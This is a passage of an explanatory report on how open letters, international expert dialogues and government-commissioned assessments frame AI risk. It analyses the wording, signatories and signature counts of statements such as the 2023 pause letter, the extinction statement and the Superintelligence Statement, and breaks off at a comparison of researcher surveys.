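# How Expert Statements and International Dialogues Shape the Framing of AI Risk

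## What expert statements, dialogues and assessments of AI risk are

AI risk usually means the harm that artificial intelligence might do. It includes accidents, misuse and two more drastic outcomes: loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system, and existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects. No experiment can settle in advance how likely the drastic outcomes are, so much of the public argument has relied on expert opinion. Since 2015, scientists and people who work at AI companies have given their opinions in short open letters, declarations agreed at private meetings, and long reports commissioned by governments. People disagree about how much these texts have changed what voters and ministers think the danger is, and the effect may well differ by type of text.

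### Three kinds of text

An expert statement is a short public text, often an open letter, whose influence comes largely from the people who sign it. A small group, usually at an advocacy organisation, settles the wording and then seeks signatures, so most signers did not write the text. The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and four others founded in 2014, has run many of the best-known statements. Signers address colleagues, newspapers and governments at the same time. Because the statements are too short to present evidence, readers who are persuaded are mostly trusting the signers.

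The people who publish a consensus statement have met and argued over its wording in person. The most relevant meetings here are Track II dialogues, unofficial gatherings of experts from different countries that are meant to inform official talks (Track I). Nonprofits or senior scientists convene them and choose the guests. The main example is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, between Chinese and Western scientists. The participants most want to reach officials who are trying to work out what the other side would accept. A sentence that an American and a Chinese scientist both accept may be more useful to such an official than ten thousand American signatures, but it is much less useful if the official suspects that one of the scientists was not free to disagree.

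A government initiates a scientific assessment by commissioning experts to review the evidence and report to policymakers, as a group of governments did with the International AI Safety Report. The assessment's authority comes from this mandate and from its procedure (references, outside reviewers, a record of where the experts disagree), and less from the experts' fame. The drawback is that the government commissioning the assessment can influence which question the experts address.

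The same people take part in expert statements, dialogues and assessments. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, signed the 2015 letter described below, helped convene the dialogues and chairs the International AI Safety Report. Because of this overlap, agreement between a letter, a dialogue and an assessment is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent groups would be.

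### Frames

Anyone who writes an expert statement or assessment of AI risk has to choose what kind of problem to present. Researchers call this choice framing, and most later researchers start from the definition that the communication scholar Entman (1993) gave in *Framing*. To frame is "to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. A frame may include all four or only some of them. In Entman's example, the cold war frame in US news presented civil wars abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral charge, and American support for the other side as the remedy.

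The claim "Companies are training AI systems that nobody fully understands" can be framed as an extinction risk, a present social harm or a race between countries.

- "Companies are training AI systems that nobody fully understands or will be able to control, and unless governments stop them everyone could die."
- "Companies are selling AI systems that nobody fully understands to employers and police forces, and regulators should make them pay for the people they have already wronged."
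- "American companies are training AI systems that nobody fully understands, Chinese companies are close behind, and Washington should see to it that the Americans get there first."

The fact about understanding appears in every version, but almost everything else changes, including who is to blame and what a legislator should do. Someone who has accepted the race version will hear a proposal to pause as a proposal to lose. Each version also omits something, present victims in the extinction version and the danger of the systems themselves in the race version. Entman held that such omissions can guide an audience as much as what a writer includes. By his account, American news coverage before the 1991 Gulf War offered two remedies, war soon or sanctions with war probably later. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait was outside the frame, so its few advocates got little coverage and won few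 supporters.

Wording alone can greatly change people's choices. Entman cites an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the experimenters described the safe option as "200 people will be saved", 72 percent chose it, but only 22 percent did when they described it as 400 deaths. Those subjects, however, had read only one paragraph and had no prior opinion. Entman lists four places where a frame exists outside the laboratory: the communicator, the text, the receiver and the surrounding culture. A frame in the text may not reach the receiver, so counting newspaper articles that mention extinction doesn't show whether readers have adopted that frame.

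### Nuclear weapons and recombinant DNA

Scientists issued joint statements and held international dialogues about nuclear weapons long before they did so about AI. On 9 July 1955, the philosopher Bertrand Russell presented a warning about nuclear war to reporters in London. Eleven eminent scientists eventually signed it, and it was one of Albert Einstein's last public acts. According to Pugwash's *London Launch of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), the manifesto led directly to a 1957 conference in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, which twenty-two scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain attended. The meetings have continued ever since. According to British Pugwash's *What is Pugwash?*, members of the national groups take part as individuals and not on behalf of any government.

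It is harder to say what the meetings achieved. Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, summarised the case for a large effect. People deeply involved in negotiating the 1963 treaty against most nuclear tests and the 1972 treaty on anti-ballistic missiles credited Pugwash directly. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev told Joseph Rotblat, a founder of the conferences, that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his own views against nuclear weapons. Rotblat and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

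Historians are more careful about how much influence they credit to Pugwash. In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) separate direct influence on policy from influence on the climate of opinion. They think Pugwash arguably had the second and may have had the first, but informal talks about nuclear weapons are poorly documented, and many of the papers are still classified. In a discussion of *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study on the Effective Altruism Forum, its writer suggested that the talks, if they had any effect, made Soviet negotiators readier to propose broad limits, but doubted that the final outcome depended on them. That seems about right, because a negotiator can easily thank the participants without knowing what would have happened otherwise. The best-documented result of the 1955 statement is the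 Pugwash dialogue that grew out of it.

The dialogue also had trouble over funding, which affects who can start one. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for the first conference and required that it meet at Pugwash, where he had a lodge. He was also friendly with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960, and anticommunists used this against the scientists. When Pugwash dropped Eaton, it struggled to find other money. In 1963 the leaders of the American group estimated that they needed $50,000 a year, but in most years they managed with about half that.

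Molecular biologists moved faster. By 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working on hybrid molecules that joined DNA from a monkey tumour virus to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. Nobody knew whether such spliced material, called *recombinant DNA*, was dangerous. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* reports Berg's memory of a summer school in Sicily that year, where about eighty people argued over the hazards until midnight while drinking beer. *A Controversy On Tape* recounts that in 1974 leading molecular biologists published a letter in *Science* and *Nature* announcing a voluntary moratorium on further experiments of this kind. From 24 to 27 February 1975 scientists met with legal experts, physicians and journalists at Asilomar, in California, to decide what should follow the moratorium.

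*Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* gives the conference's two principles: scientists should build containment into the design of an experiment, and the containment's effectiveness should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The conference also sorted experiments into classes and set a level of containment for each. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines the next year. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) compares the meeting, which individual scientists organised, with the Biological Weapons Convention, which states organised and which came into effect a month later.

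One reason Asilomar moved so fast is that the people calling for restraint ran the experiments and could stop them themselves. The signers of the 1955 statement on nuclear weapons did not control the weapons and had to persuade the governments that did. Some of the AI experts who sign warnings run the companies that build the systems, but most have no say in what those companies do.

### The first AI texts

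The Future of Life Institute made the first large AI letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), easy to sign. It circulated the letter at a conference in Puerto Rico in the first days of January and released it about a week later. The letter is four paragraphs long. The signers expected huge benefits from AI, mentioned "potential pitfalls" without naming one, and recommended more research on making systems robust and beneficial, writing that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". An attached document set out the research, including work on how people could keep control of very capable systems.

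In Entman's terms, the text has a problem and a remedy but no culprit, and nobody is asked to stop doing anything. This probably explains why such a wide range of people signed it. They included Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued for years that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. The three founders of DeepMind, the physicist Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Jen-Hsun Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, also signed. Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI signed while complaining that one-sided talk of danger was giving the field a bad name. A text that all of these people could accept shows outsiders that AI safety is a respectable subject, but it gives ministers very little guidance on what to do.

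The number of signatories kept growing, so any cited count depends on its date. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from a Cambridge research centre, listed over 70 signatories on 11 January. The magazine of the main AI society reprinted the letter later that year with nearly 7,000, and the total is now 11,251. The signatories had asked for research, and some of it followed quickly. Musk gave the institute $10 million, and the institute granted about $7 million to 37 projects in a first round.

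Two years later the institute took more than a hundred researchers and other thinkers to Asilomar, deliberately echoing the 1975 meeting there. The new meeting produced Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), which has 23 short principles and 5,720 signatures, about 1,800 of them from AI and robotics researchers. The principles include all three frames from the example above. Privacy and judicial transparency appear under ethics, number 18 covers an arms race in autonomous weapons, and number 21 covers the need to plan for "catastrophic or existential risks". Under number 23, superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks, should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity. In 2025 the institute launched a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

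Unlike the biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975, participants in the 2017 Asilomar conference on AI didn't set containment levels or name a class of experiments to avoid. A company could endorse all 23 of their principles without changing its practices.

### Epistemic communities

In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on epistemic communities, the political scientist Haas (1992) used the concept to explain why governments sometimes take up expert advice but often do not. An epistemic community is "a network of professionals with recognized expertise and competence in a particular domain" and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. Haas argued that, unlike an interest group, they would withdraw from the debate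 if the evidence turned against their shared causal beliefs.

Haas expected such a network to matter only when decision makers are too uncertain to tell what their own interests are. They often look for help only after a shock, such as a crisis or alarming findings in the news. Experts have more influence when officials hold few fixed views on the issue, typically because they are regulating it for the first time. Members of the network also need positions in advisory bodies and regulatory agencies, or their influence fades. When experts split into factions, politicians tend to settle the issue on political grounds.

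By this standard, people who sign the same statement do not necessarily form an epistemic community. LeCun and Yudkowsky both signed a statement about research in 2015 but shared hardly any causal beliefs. The networks Haas had in mind were fairly small, so the regular participants in a dialogue or the writers of an assessment are better candidates, and an assessment also gives its writers access to government from the start. However, Haas was explaining the influence of such communities, and said plainly that the knowledge they agree on need not be true. The evidence for the theory is also narrow. Cross (2013) complained in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that most researchers had studied only groups of scientists, one case at a time.

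Haas described a method for testing claims of influence, close to what political scientists now call process tracing, in which the researcher checks each step between the supposed cause and the outcome. The researcher identifies the expert community's members and their beliefs, follows what they did and whom they reached, works out which policies were already under consideration before they became involved, and looks for other explanations. If the experts had influence, countries where they were active should differ from countries where they were not. Haas called this work "straightforward but painstaking", and nobody has done it for most texts on AI risk.

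### The main texts since 2015

The Future of Life Institute hosts the letters for which this report gives exact signature counts. The count for the superintelligence statement is from September 2026. A red line is an AI capability or behaviour that the proposers say must never be allowed.

- January 2015: open letter on research priorities for robust and beneficial AI (11,251 signatures)
- July 2015: open letter from AI and robotics researchers on autonomous weapons (34,378)
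- January 2017: Asilomar AI Principles (5,720)
- Mid-2018: Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge (5,218)
- March 2023: *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, open letter (31,810)
- May 2023: the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk
- October 2023: first International Dialogue on AI Safety, Ditchley Park, England
- February 2024: open letter from the Elders and the Future of Life Institute on existential threats (2,672)
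- March 2024: second International Dialogue, Beijing, on red lines
- May 2024: interim version of the International AI Safety Report
- June 2024: *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, from current and former AI company employees
- September 2024: third International Dialogue, Venice
- January 2025: first full International AI Safety Report
- May 2025: Singapore Consensus on AI safety research priorities
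- July 2025: fourth International Dialogue, Shanghai
- September 2025: Global Call for AI Red Lines
- October 2025: Statement on Superintelligence (134,015)
- February 2026: second International AI Safety Report
- March 2026: Pro-Human AI Declaration (more than a million signatures by September 2026)

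## How a statement is worded

People who draft an expert statement want to make definite claims and attract a long, impressive list of signers. These aims conflict because each added claim gives somebody a reason not to sign.

### The cost of an added claim

Suppose an organiser approaches 1,000 people with three claims. Ninety percent accept that advanced AI carries serious risks, 70 percent that governments should regulate it, and 50 percent that companies should stop training larger systems now. Suppose also that knowing someone's view on one claim doesn't help predict their view on another, and that people sign only if they accept every claim in the statement.

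- The first claim alone can gain 1,000 × 0.9 = 900 signatures.
- The first two claims together can gain 900 × 0.7 = 630.
- All three can gain 630 × 0.5 = 315.

A minister would learn nothing about support for stopping from the 900 signatures, although 500 of the 1,000 people favour it. The 315 signatures would be much more informative, but they come from less than a third of the group. An organiser could instead circulate three separate texts and gain 900, 700 and 500 signatures. That would be the most informative result, but busy people seldom answer three requests, and newspapers probably wouldn't cover all three texts.

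The independence assumption is the weakest part of this example. If everyone who wants companies to stop also accepts the other two claims, the full text gets 500 signatures. If 100 people reject only the first claim, another 300 only the second and another 500 only the third, it gets 100. So the same percentages allow anything from 100 to 500 signatures. The count would probably be near the top of that range for a circle of like-minded researchers, and probably lower for a coalition of executives, academics and clergy, since each group objects to something different.

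The assumption also obscures who declines to sign. If all the company heads reject the third claim, none of them will sign the full text, and a reader who sees only the total number of signatures can't tell that they are missing. The example also leaves out the signatures that an extra claim can gain, since some people refuse to sign a statement that omits something they care about.

Longer statements don't always get fewer signatures, because organisers approach different numbers of people. The pause letter of March 2023 is the longest of the three texts compared below, and it has tens of thousands of signatures. The one-sentence extinction statement had just over 350 when it came out that May. The effect of added content is easier to see in who signed. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that the pause letter had few signatures from the leading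 AI companies, while the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the extinction statement.

| | Pause letter (March 2023) | Extinction statement (May 2023) | Superintelligence Statement (October 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm named | Propaganda, loss of jobs, replacement by nonhuman minds, loss of control of civilisation | Extinction | None in the statement itself; the preamble lists harms from economic obsolescence to extinction |
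| Comparison drawn | Human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research, eugenics (all in a note) | Pandemics and nuclear war | None |
| Action asked for | A pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, shared safety protocols, seven governance measures | A global priority, with no specific measure | A prohibition on developing superintelligence |
| Addressee | AI labs, and governments if the labs do not act quickly | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular, though only governments can prohibit |
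| Condition for ending any ban | At least six months must pass; no test for resuming | No ban | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in |

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is about 600 words long without its notes, and it has all four parts of a frame as Entman defines it. The problem is a set of harms, which the institute put as questions about whether to let machines spread propaganda, to automate every job, to develop minds that might replace humans, and to risk losing control of civilisation. The cause is a race between AI companies. The moral judgment is that "unelected tech leaders" should not be making such decisions, and the remedy is a pause.

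The institute was evidently trying to bring together people who worry about present harms and people who worry about extinction. In the notes, it cited both *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender and three colleagues on the harms of language models, and *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on existential risk from AI.

The institute asked all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. During the pause, labs and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute also listed seven measures as a minimum for governance, including new regulators, tracking of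 large pools of computing power, watermarks to help people recognise synthetic content, and liability for harm that AI causes. Researchers who wanted the pause but opposed the liability rule had to either sign the whole statement or not sign at all.

In its letter, the institute quoted a claim from OpenAI, a likely opponent. OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and the institute added, "We agree. That point is now." This didn't win over Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause".

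Altman had a point, and the institute supplied some of the nuance in the following days. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter in consultation with experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and with the heads of several nonprofits. The other signers first heard of the letter when the institute asked them to sign, so they could not get its wording changed. The institute explained that "more powerful than GPT-4" could mean a training run that used more than a certain amount of computation, but gave no figure. It argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, and conceded that the governance measures would take longer. Neither point is a reason to think a six-month pause would be long enough.

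The institute also said that its answers did not necessarily reflect the signers' views and that not all of them agreed with it "a hundred percent". So no signer had endorsed these answers, though they are the most precise account of the letter's demand.

A specific demand can also cause trouble for people who never signed it. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) writes that he thought the pause letter deeply flawed and declined to sign it. He was glad at first that it existed, but came to regret this. For years afterwards, he writes, opponents used the letter against anyone who warned about advanced AI, as if everyone who worried about it had wanted a pause in 2023. He also thinks the letter weakened the extinction statement that followed.

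### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single 22-word sentence. The signers hold that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority" alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no probability or date, and it doesn't specify what kind of AI might cause extinction, how it might do so, or who should reduce the risk.

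David Krueger, a machine learning researcher then at Cambridge, initiated the statement and proposed keeping it to one sentence. The center, a San Francisco nonprofit, first showed it to a few prominent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Roose reported that it then reached several of the major AI companies, where some employees signed. By starting with Hinton, the center could show later signers a name they respected. The arithmetic above does not account for this.

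Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said the statement was short because longer ones can lose their core message and "people might object to small details" (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*). He also told Roose that he wanted to unite experts who shared a general concern but might disagree about the specific risks or how to prevent them.

The statement left out policy proposals for the same reason. Hendrycks did not want to push for "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", which he thought would dilute the message, and he hoped the statement would lead people to think more about policies. Meyer was less charitable, suggesting that the lack of detail attracted company heads because it left their options open.

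Hendrycks gave separate reasons for the comparisons to pandemics and nuclear war in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). He said the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19, and argued that it was not too early to set up institutions so that AI would not catch people off guard in the same way. He cited countries' cooperation to reduce the risk of nuclear war as a success, and wanted the same level of effort for AI. He also compared the moment to the conversations nuclear scientists had before anyone had built an atomic bomb.

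These arguments are about preparation and cooperation, and they don't depend on AI being as dangerous as nuclear weapons. The sentence lists AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war without comparing the size of the risks. But the center titled its press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", a stronger claim than the one people had signed.

Climate change is the obvious omission from the statement. Climate scientists and the environmentalist Bill McKibben signed it, but naming climate change would probably have put off some American conservatives, and perhaps some environmentalists who would have resented the comparison.

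The extinction statement had no small details to dispute, so critics objected to its subject. Bender, whose work the Future of Life Institute had cited in March, dismissed it on Twitter, writing that people should worry about the real harms companies are doing in the name of AI and "not abt Skynet", the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. Hendrycks had tried to forestall this criticism by mentioning misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks in the press release, but neither is in the statement itself.

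### The Superintelligence Statement

By 2025 some campaigners wanted a text that the heads of AI companies would find hard to sign. The Future of Life Institute's Superintelligence Statement is about 30 words long. Its signers call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which governments should not lift until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports building it. A preamble lists the harms, which range from economic obsolescence, lost civil liberties and threats to national security to possible human extinction.

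Max Tegmark, the institute's president, explained the new statement's purpose in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* (2025). He divided people who worry about AI safety into those who want their own company or country to build superintelligence first, and safely, and those who do not want a race to it at all. Both groups had signed the extinction statement, so it could not show the public or politicians that they disagreed. Tegmark wanted the new statement to separate them. He offered it to the heads of all the leading American AI companies, but none signed, and unusually for a drafter, he counted the missing names as part of the result.

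The two conditions for lifting the ban put off some potential signers, for reasons the institute may not have expected. One commenter on Tegmark's post had signed the extinction statement and would happily have signed the new one if its only condition had been scientific consensus. The commenter would not accept the condition of public buy-in, because it seemed likely to mean a poll or a referendum, and good policies are sometimes unpopular.

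Dean Ball, a critic of the statement, objected to its safety condition. Mowshowitz quotes him as writing that he would have stayed silent if the text had been "we shouldn't do this ever", but that he did not see how research could continue under a ban that lasted until someone had shown superintelligence to be safe. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, was surprised because he imagined the drafters had added the condition to appeal to people like Ball. Mowshowitz doubted Ball would have kept quiet.

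Leaving the condition out also deters some people from signing. *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, by the organisers of another one-sentence statement for a ban, lists the reasons that researchers who agreed with them gave for declining. Some would not support a permanent ban, and some complained that the text contained no way to lift it. Others disliked an ambiguous term, preferred their own wording or wanted the statement to mention their particular concern. The organisers could not easily change the text, because each change would have meant asking everyone who had already signed to confirm that they still agreed.

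One commenter told the organisers they had worked in the wrong order. Organisers should first ask the researchers they most want what they would be willing to sign, and then revise the text until none of them has a serious objection. The commenter believed that the Center for AI Safety had done something like this. Another commenter, who had received the Superintelligence Statement in secret before its launch, thought the institute had already secured some major signers by then. If so, the institute had learned something since the pause letter. The drawback of this method is that whoever the organisers consult first decides what everyone else can sign.

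The institute left "superintelligence" loosely defined. The statement's preamble describes it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The launch announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, copy dated 2026), defines it as AI that outperforms all humans at "most cognitive tasks". Companies would reach the second standard sooner, and a ban based on it would cover more research. A commenter from OpenAI refused to sign partly because there is no agreed definition of superintelligence, or of work on it as distinct from other AI research. The commenter therefore expected any law based on the statement to turn out badly and to drive development into secrecy.

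Tegmark responded to such complaints by saying that lawyers and legislators should settle the definitions once there is the political will for a ban. In an exchange with Ball, he argued that people were right to want child labour banned before they had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to carry out.

Tegmark is right that campaigns usually come before definitions, but the child labour example is weaker than it looks. Everyone could recognise a seven-year-old in a cotton mill as child labour before any law defined the term. Nobody has yet seen a superintelligence, and a ban would have to stop the research that leads to one, which may look much like other research until a late stage.

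### One sentence, several meanings

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, signed the extinction statement and regretted it within days. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he explained that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, which he took to mean that AI was something "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". He thought that matching governments' efforts on future pandemics was a very low bar. When he saw that nearly all the headlines were about extinction, he concluded that he should have focused on that word, and that he should learn not to sign group statements.

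Krueger, who initiated the same statement, thinks that human extinction is more likely than not on the current course. Bengio signed too, and DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* reported several dangers he had in mind, including a badly specified goal, subgoals an AI system invents for itself, and something like evolutionary pressure towards selfishness. A minister who read only the statement and the names could not tell Schneier's opinion from Krueger's. Three critics of the statement, Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, argued that most of the signers believed runaway AI was still a long way off, a claim that cannot be checked from the statement's wording.

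The Superintelligence Statement is more specific, but its supporters disagree about it too. Tegmark announced that experts want to ban superintelligence. Russell, who signed, called the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Mowshowitz, who also signed, reads it as forbidding work with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence under present conditions. Ball thinks a ban could work only if a world body with almost unchecked power enforced it. They would probably not all support the same bill.

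Supporters of brief statements mostly accept that the words are vague, but argue that they were not meant to be precise. The Center for AI Safety wrote in its preamble that people find it "difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to "open up discussion". It also wanted to create *common knowledge*, which means that people know something and also know that everyone else knows it. Many researchers may privately fear extinction but keep quiet if each one thinks the others would laugh. Hendrycks told Roose that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers", and he described the statement as a coming-out for industry leaders who had worried in private. Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that for most of his time in the field, researchers had treated human extinction as a taboo topic and feared for their careers if they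 raised it.

A vague sentence may be good enough for this purpose. A doctoral student who wants to work on extinction risk can point out that Hinton signed a statement containing the word "extinction", and it matters little whether he puts the risk at 5 percent or 50, as long as he meant the word. Schneier signed without meaning it, and nobody knows how many others read the sentence as he did. His reading is easier to understand in light of the preamble, where the center wrote of "severe risks" and didn't mention extinction.

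The writer Scott Alexander defended the Superintelligence Statement on similar grounds, arguing that people can first establish that many of them care and then work out specific plans. The 2023 preamble, however, was meant to create common knowledge that many experts take severe risks seriously, while the 2025 preamble was meant to create common knowledge that many oppose "a rush to superintelligence". Someone can take severe risks seriously and still work at a company that is trying to build superintelligence, as several signers of the 2023 statement did.

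Krueger regards the 2023 statement as a watershed, but he told Mattila in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab* that he had hoped for more reaction from governments. The statement was a single sentence and proposed no specific measure for them to adopt or reject.

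## Who signs, and what a list of names shows

After settling the wording of an expert statement, organisers usually privately ask well-known people to sign it, publish it with their names, and then let others add theirs.

### How organisers collect names

The Future of Life Institute approached leading researchers and people in the industry weeks before it published the pause letter. Struckman and Kupiec found in *Why They're Worried* (2023) that hundreds of them signed. An early signer gets a private request, perhaps from a colleague, and can't be sure who else will be on the list. Later signers can see Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk at the top of the list and may sign partly because of them, so their signatures are weaker evidence of what they would have concluded on their own.

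The institute had sent the pause letter to journalists under embargo, but someone shared it on social media early, and pranksters added names before the institute was ready. Pirate Wires reported that Sam Altman and Bill Gates were at the top of the list before the embargo lifted, and that the rapper Ja Rule was also on it. Altman's name was the most misleading, because he seemed to be asking his own company to stop training its next model. Other false signatures included those of the Chinese president Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, who publicly opposed the letter.

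Anthony Aguirre, then vice-president of the Future of Life Institute, told Pirate Wires that its staff had removed Altman's and Gates's names and tightened their vetting. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, the institute then began to verify each new signer. On 31 March 2023, the institute told readers that everyone "on top of the list" was genuine, which left open how many of the names further down were. The false Xi Jinping signature gave readers a reason to doubt the rest of the list, even though a few false names among a thousand hardly change the total.

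Counts of the pause letter's signatures from the first weeks are hard to reconcile. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 on 29 March. Three days later, Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'* reported about 1,800, citing the Guardian. But at about the same time, the institute claimed more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors, presumably because it had received many signatures that it had not yet put on the page. Struckman and Kupiec reported over 50,000 signatures within two months, while the institute now shows 31,810. The larger figure probably included unchecked names.

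The Superintelligence Statement grew in the same way. In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety reported over 50,000 signatures, and the total has since more than doubled. Because anyone can sign, this growth is evidence of public interest and the organisers' reach, but it is almost no evidence of what experts think.

### Why people signed the pause letter

Struckman and Kupiec, then students at MIT, asked early signers of the pause letter why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred who had public addresses and nearly every early signer from MIT, 143 people in all. Thirty-seven took part, 21 in interviews and the rest through online forms.

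Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and some thought a pause was the wrong step. Most did not share the institute's focus on existential risk. One anonymous signer had not read all of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but signed because he saw the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders agreed that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but he expected the letter to have an impact because of its main signers.

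The signers had many different worries. Vardi expected more and better phishing emails. Others feared mass unemployment, political manipulation or the concentration of power in a few companies. Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist in Bristol, thought companies were doing "bad engineering" by releasing products they did not understand, and asked people to imagine running a railway that way. James Koppel, a software researcher, was one of the few whose main worry was extinction, and argued that even a 1 percent chance of it was enough reason not to build more powerful systems.

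They did agree that companies were developing AI too fast and that governments should not leave it entirely to the market. Many also signed with another aim in mind. Winfield wanted to get regulators' attention. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave as expected, would have been happy with more public attention to the risks even if the moratorium failed. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, said signers weigh up a document like this, and that "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

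These interviews cannot show what share of all the signers had such reservations. Three quarters of the people Struckman and Kupiec emailed did not contribute, and signers who agreed with every line may have felt they had little to explain. MIT is overrepresented, and the two students acknowledge sampling bias and a very small sample. Still, a few cases like Vardi's are enough to show that signing a text does not always mean agreeing with it. Bruce Schneier's regret over the extinction statement is a similar case, except that Vardi knew he disagreed when he signed.

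### Why a signature count does not measure agreement

Even if every signer agreed with every word, the number of signatures would not reveal how many experts agree. It depends on three quantities:

signatures = eligible experts × share who agree × share of those who agree who sign

Suppose there are 10,000 eligible experts and a statement has 400 signatures from them.

- If 80 percent agree and 5 percent of those who agree sign, the count is 10,000 × 0.80 × 0.05 = 400.
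- If 10 percent agree and 40 percent of those who agree sign, the count is 10,000 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 400.

In the first case, the signers belong to a large majority, most of whom didn't sign because they never saw the statement, were too busy or feared for their jobs. In the second, they belong to a small, well-organised minority. In both cases, it would be true for a newspaper to report that 400 experts signed and for critics to reply that 96 percent did not. The critics' reply is no better as evidence, because people who didn't sign aren't necessarily opposed.

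An organiser who emails strangers might at best get signatures from 5 percent of those who agree with a statement, while one who works through a close network of colleagues might get 40 percent. The number of signatures can also double without anybody changing their mind, if the organiser sends reminders or buys advertising.

If the 400 signers are genuine and mean what they signed, at least 4 percent of the experts agree. That is enough to refute the claim that no serious researcher worries about extinction, though Geoffrey Hinton's signature may be stronger evidence against that claim than the other 399. But 4 percent is far too few to show what most researchers think.

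Readers could learn more if organisers also published how many people they asked and how many declined. Max Tegmark did this for one small group, the company heads who did not sign the Superintelligence Statement. A list is also more informative when the group eligible to sign is clearly defined. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a 2026 statement on preparing for a possible slowdown. Readers can at least compare that number with the size of the companies' staffs.

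### Surveys of AI researchers

Unlike signed statements, surveys also count people who disagree. Katja Grace and colleagues ran the best-known survey of AI researchers in 2023. Field (2025) ran a much smaller one for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) ran the largest in June and July 2024 and reported it in *What are AI researchers worried about?*

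| | Grace and colleagues | Field | O’Donovan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People invited | Authors at major AI conferences and journals | 1,090 people, mostly authors at one major conference | 99,516 authors of AI-related papers |
| Answers | 2,778, about 15 percent; 1,321 to the question below | 111, about 10 percent | 4,260 analysed; stated response rate 7.6 percent |
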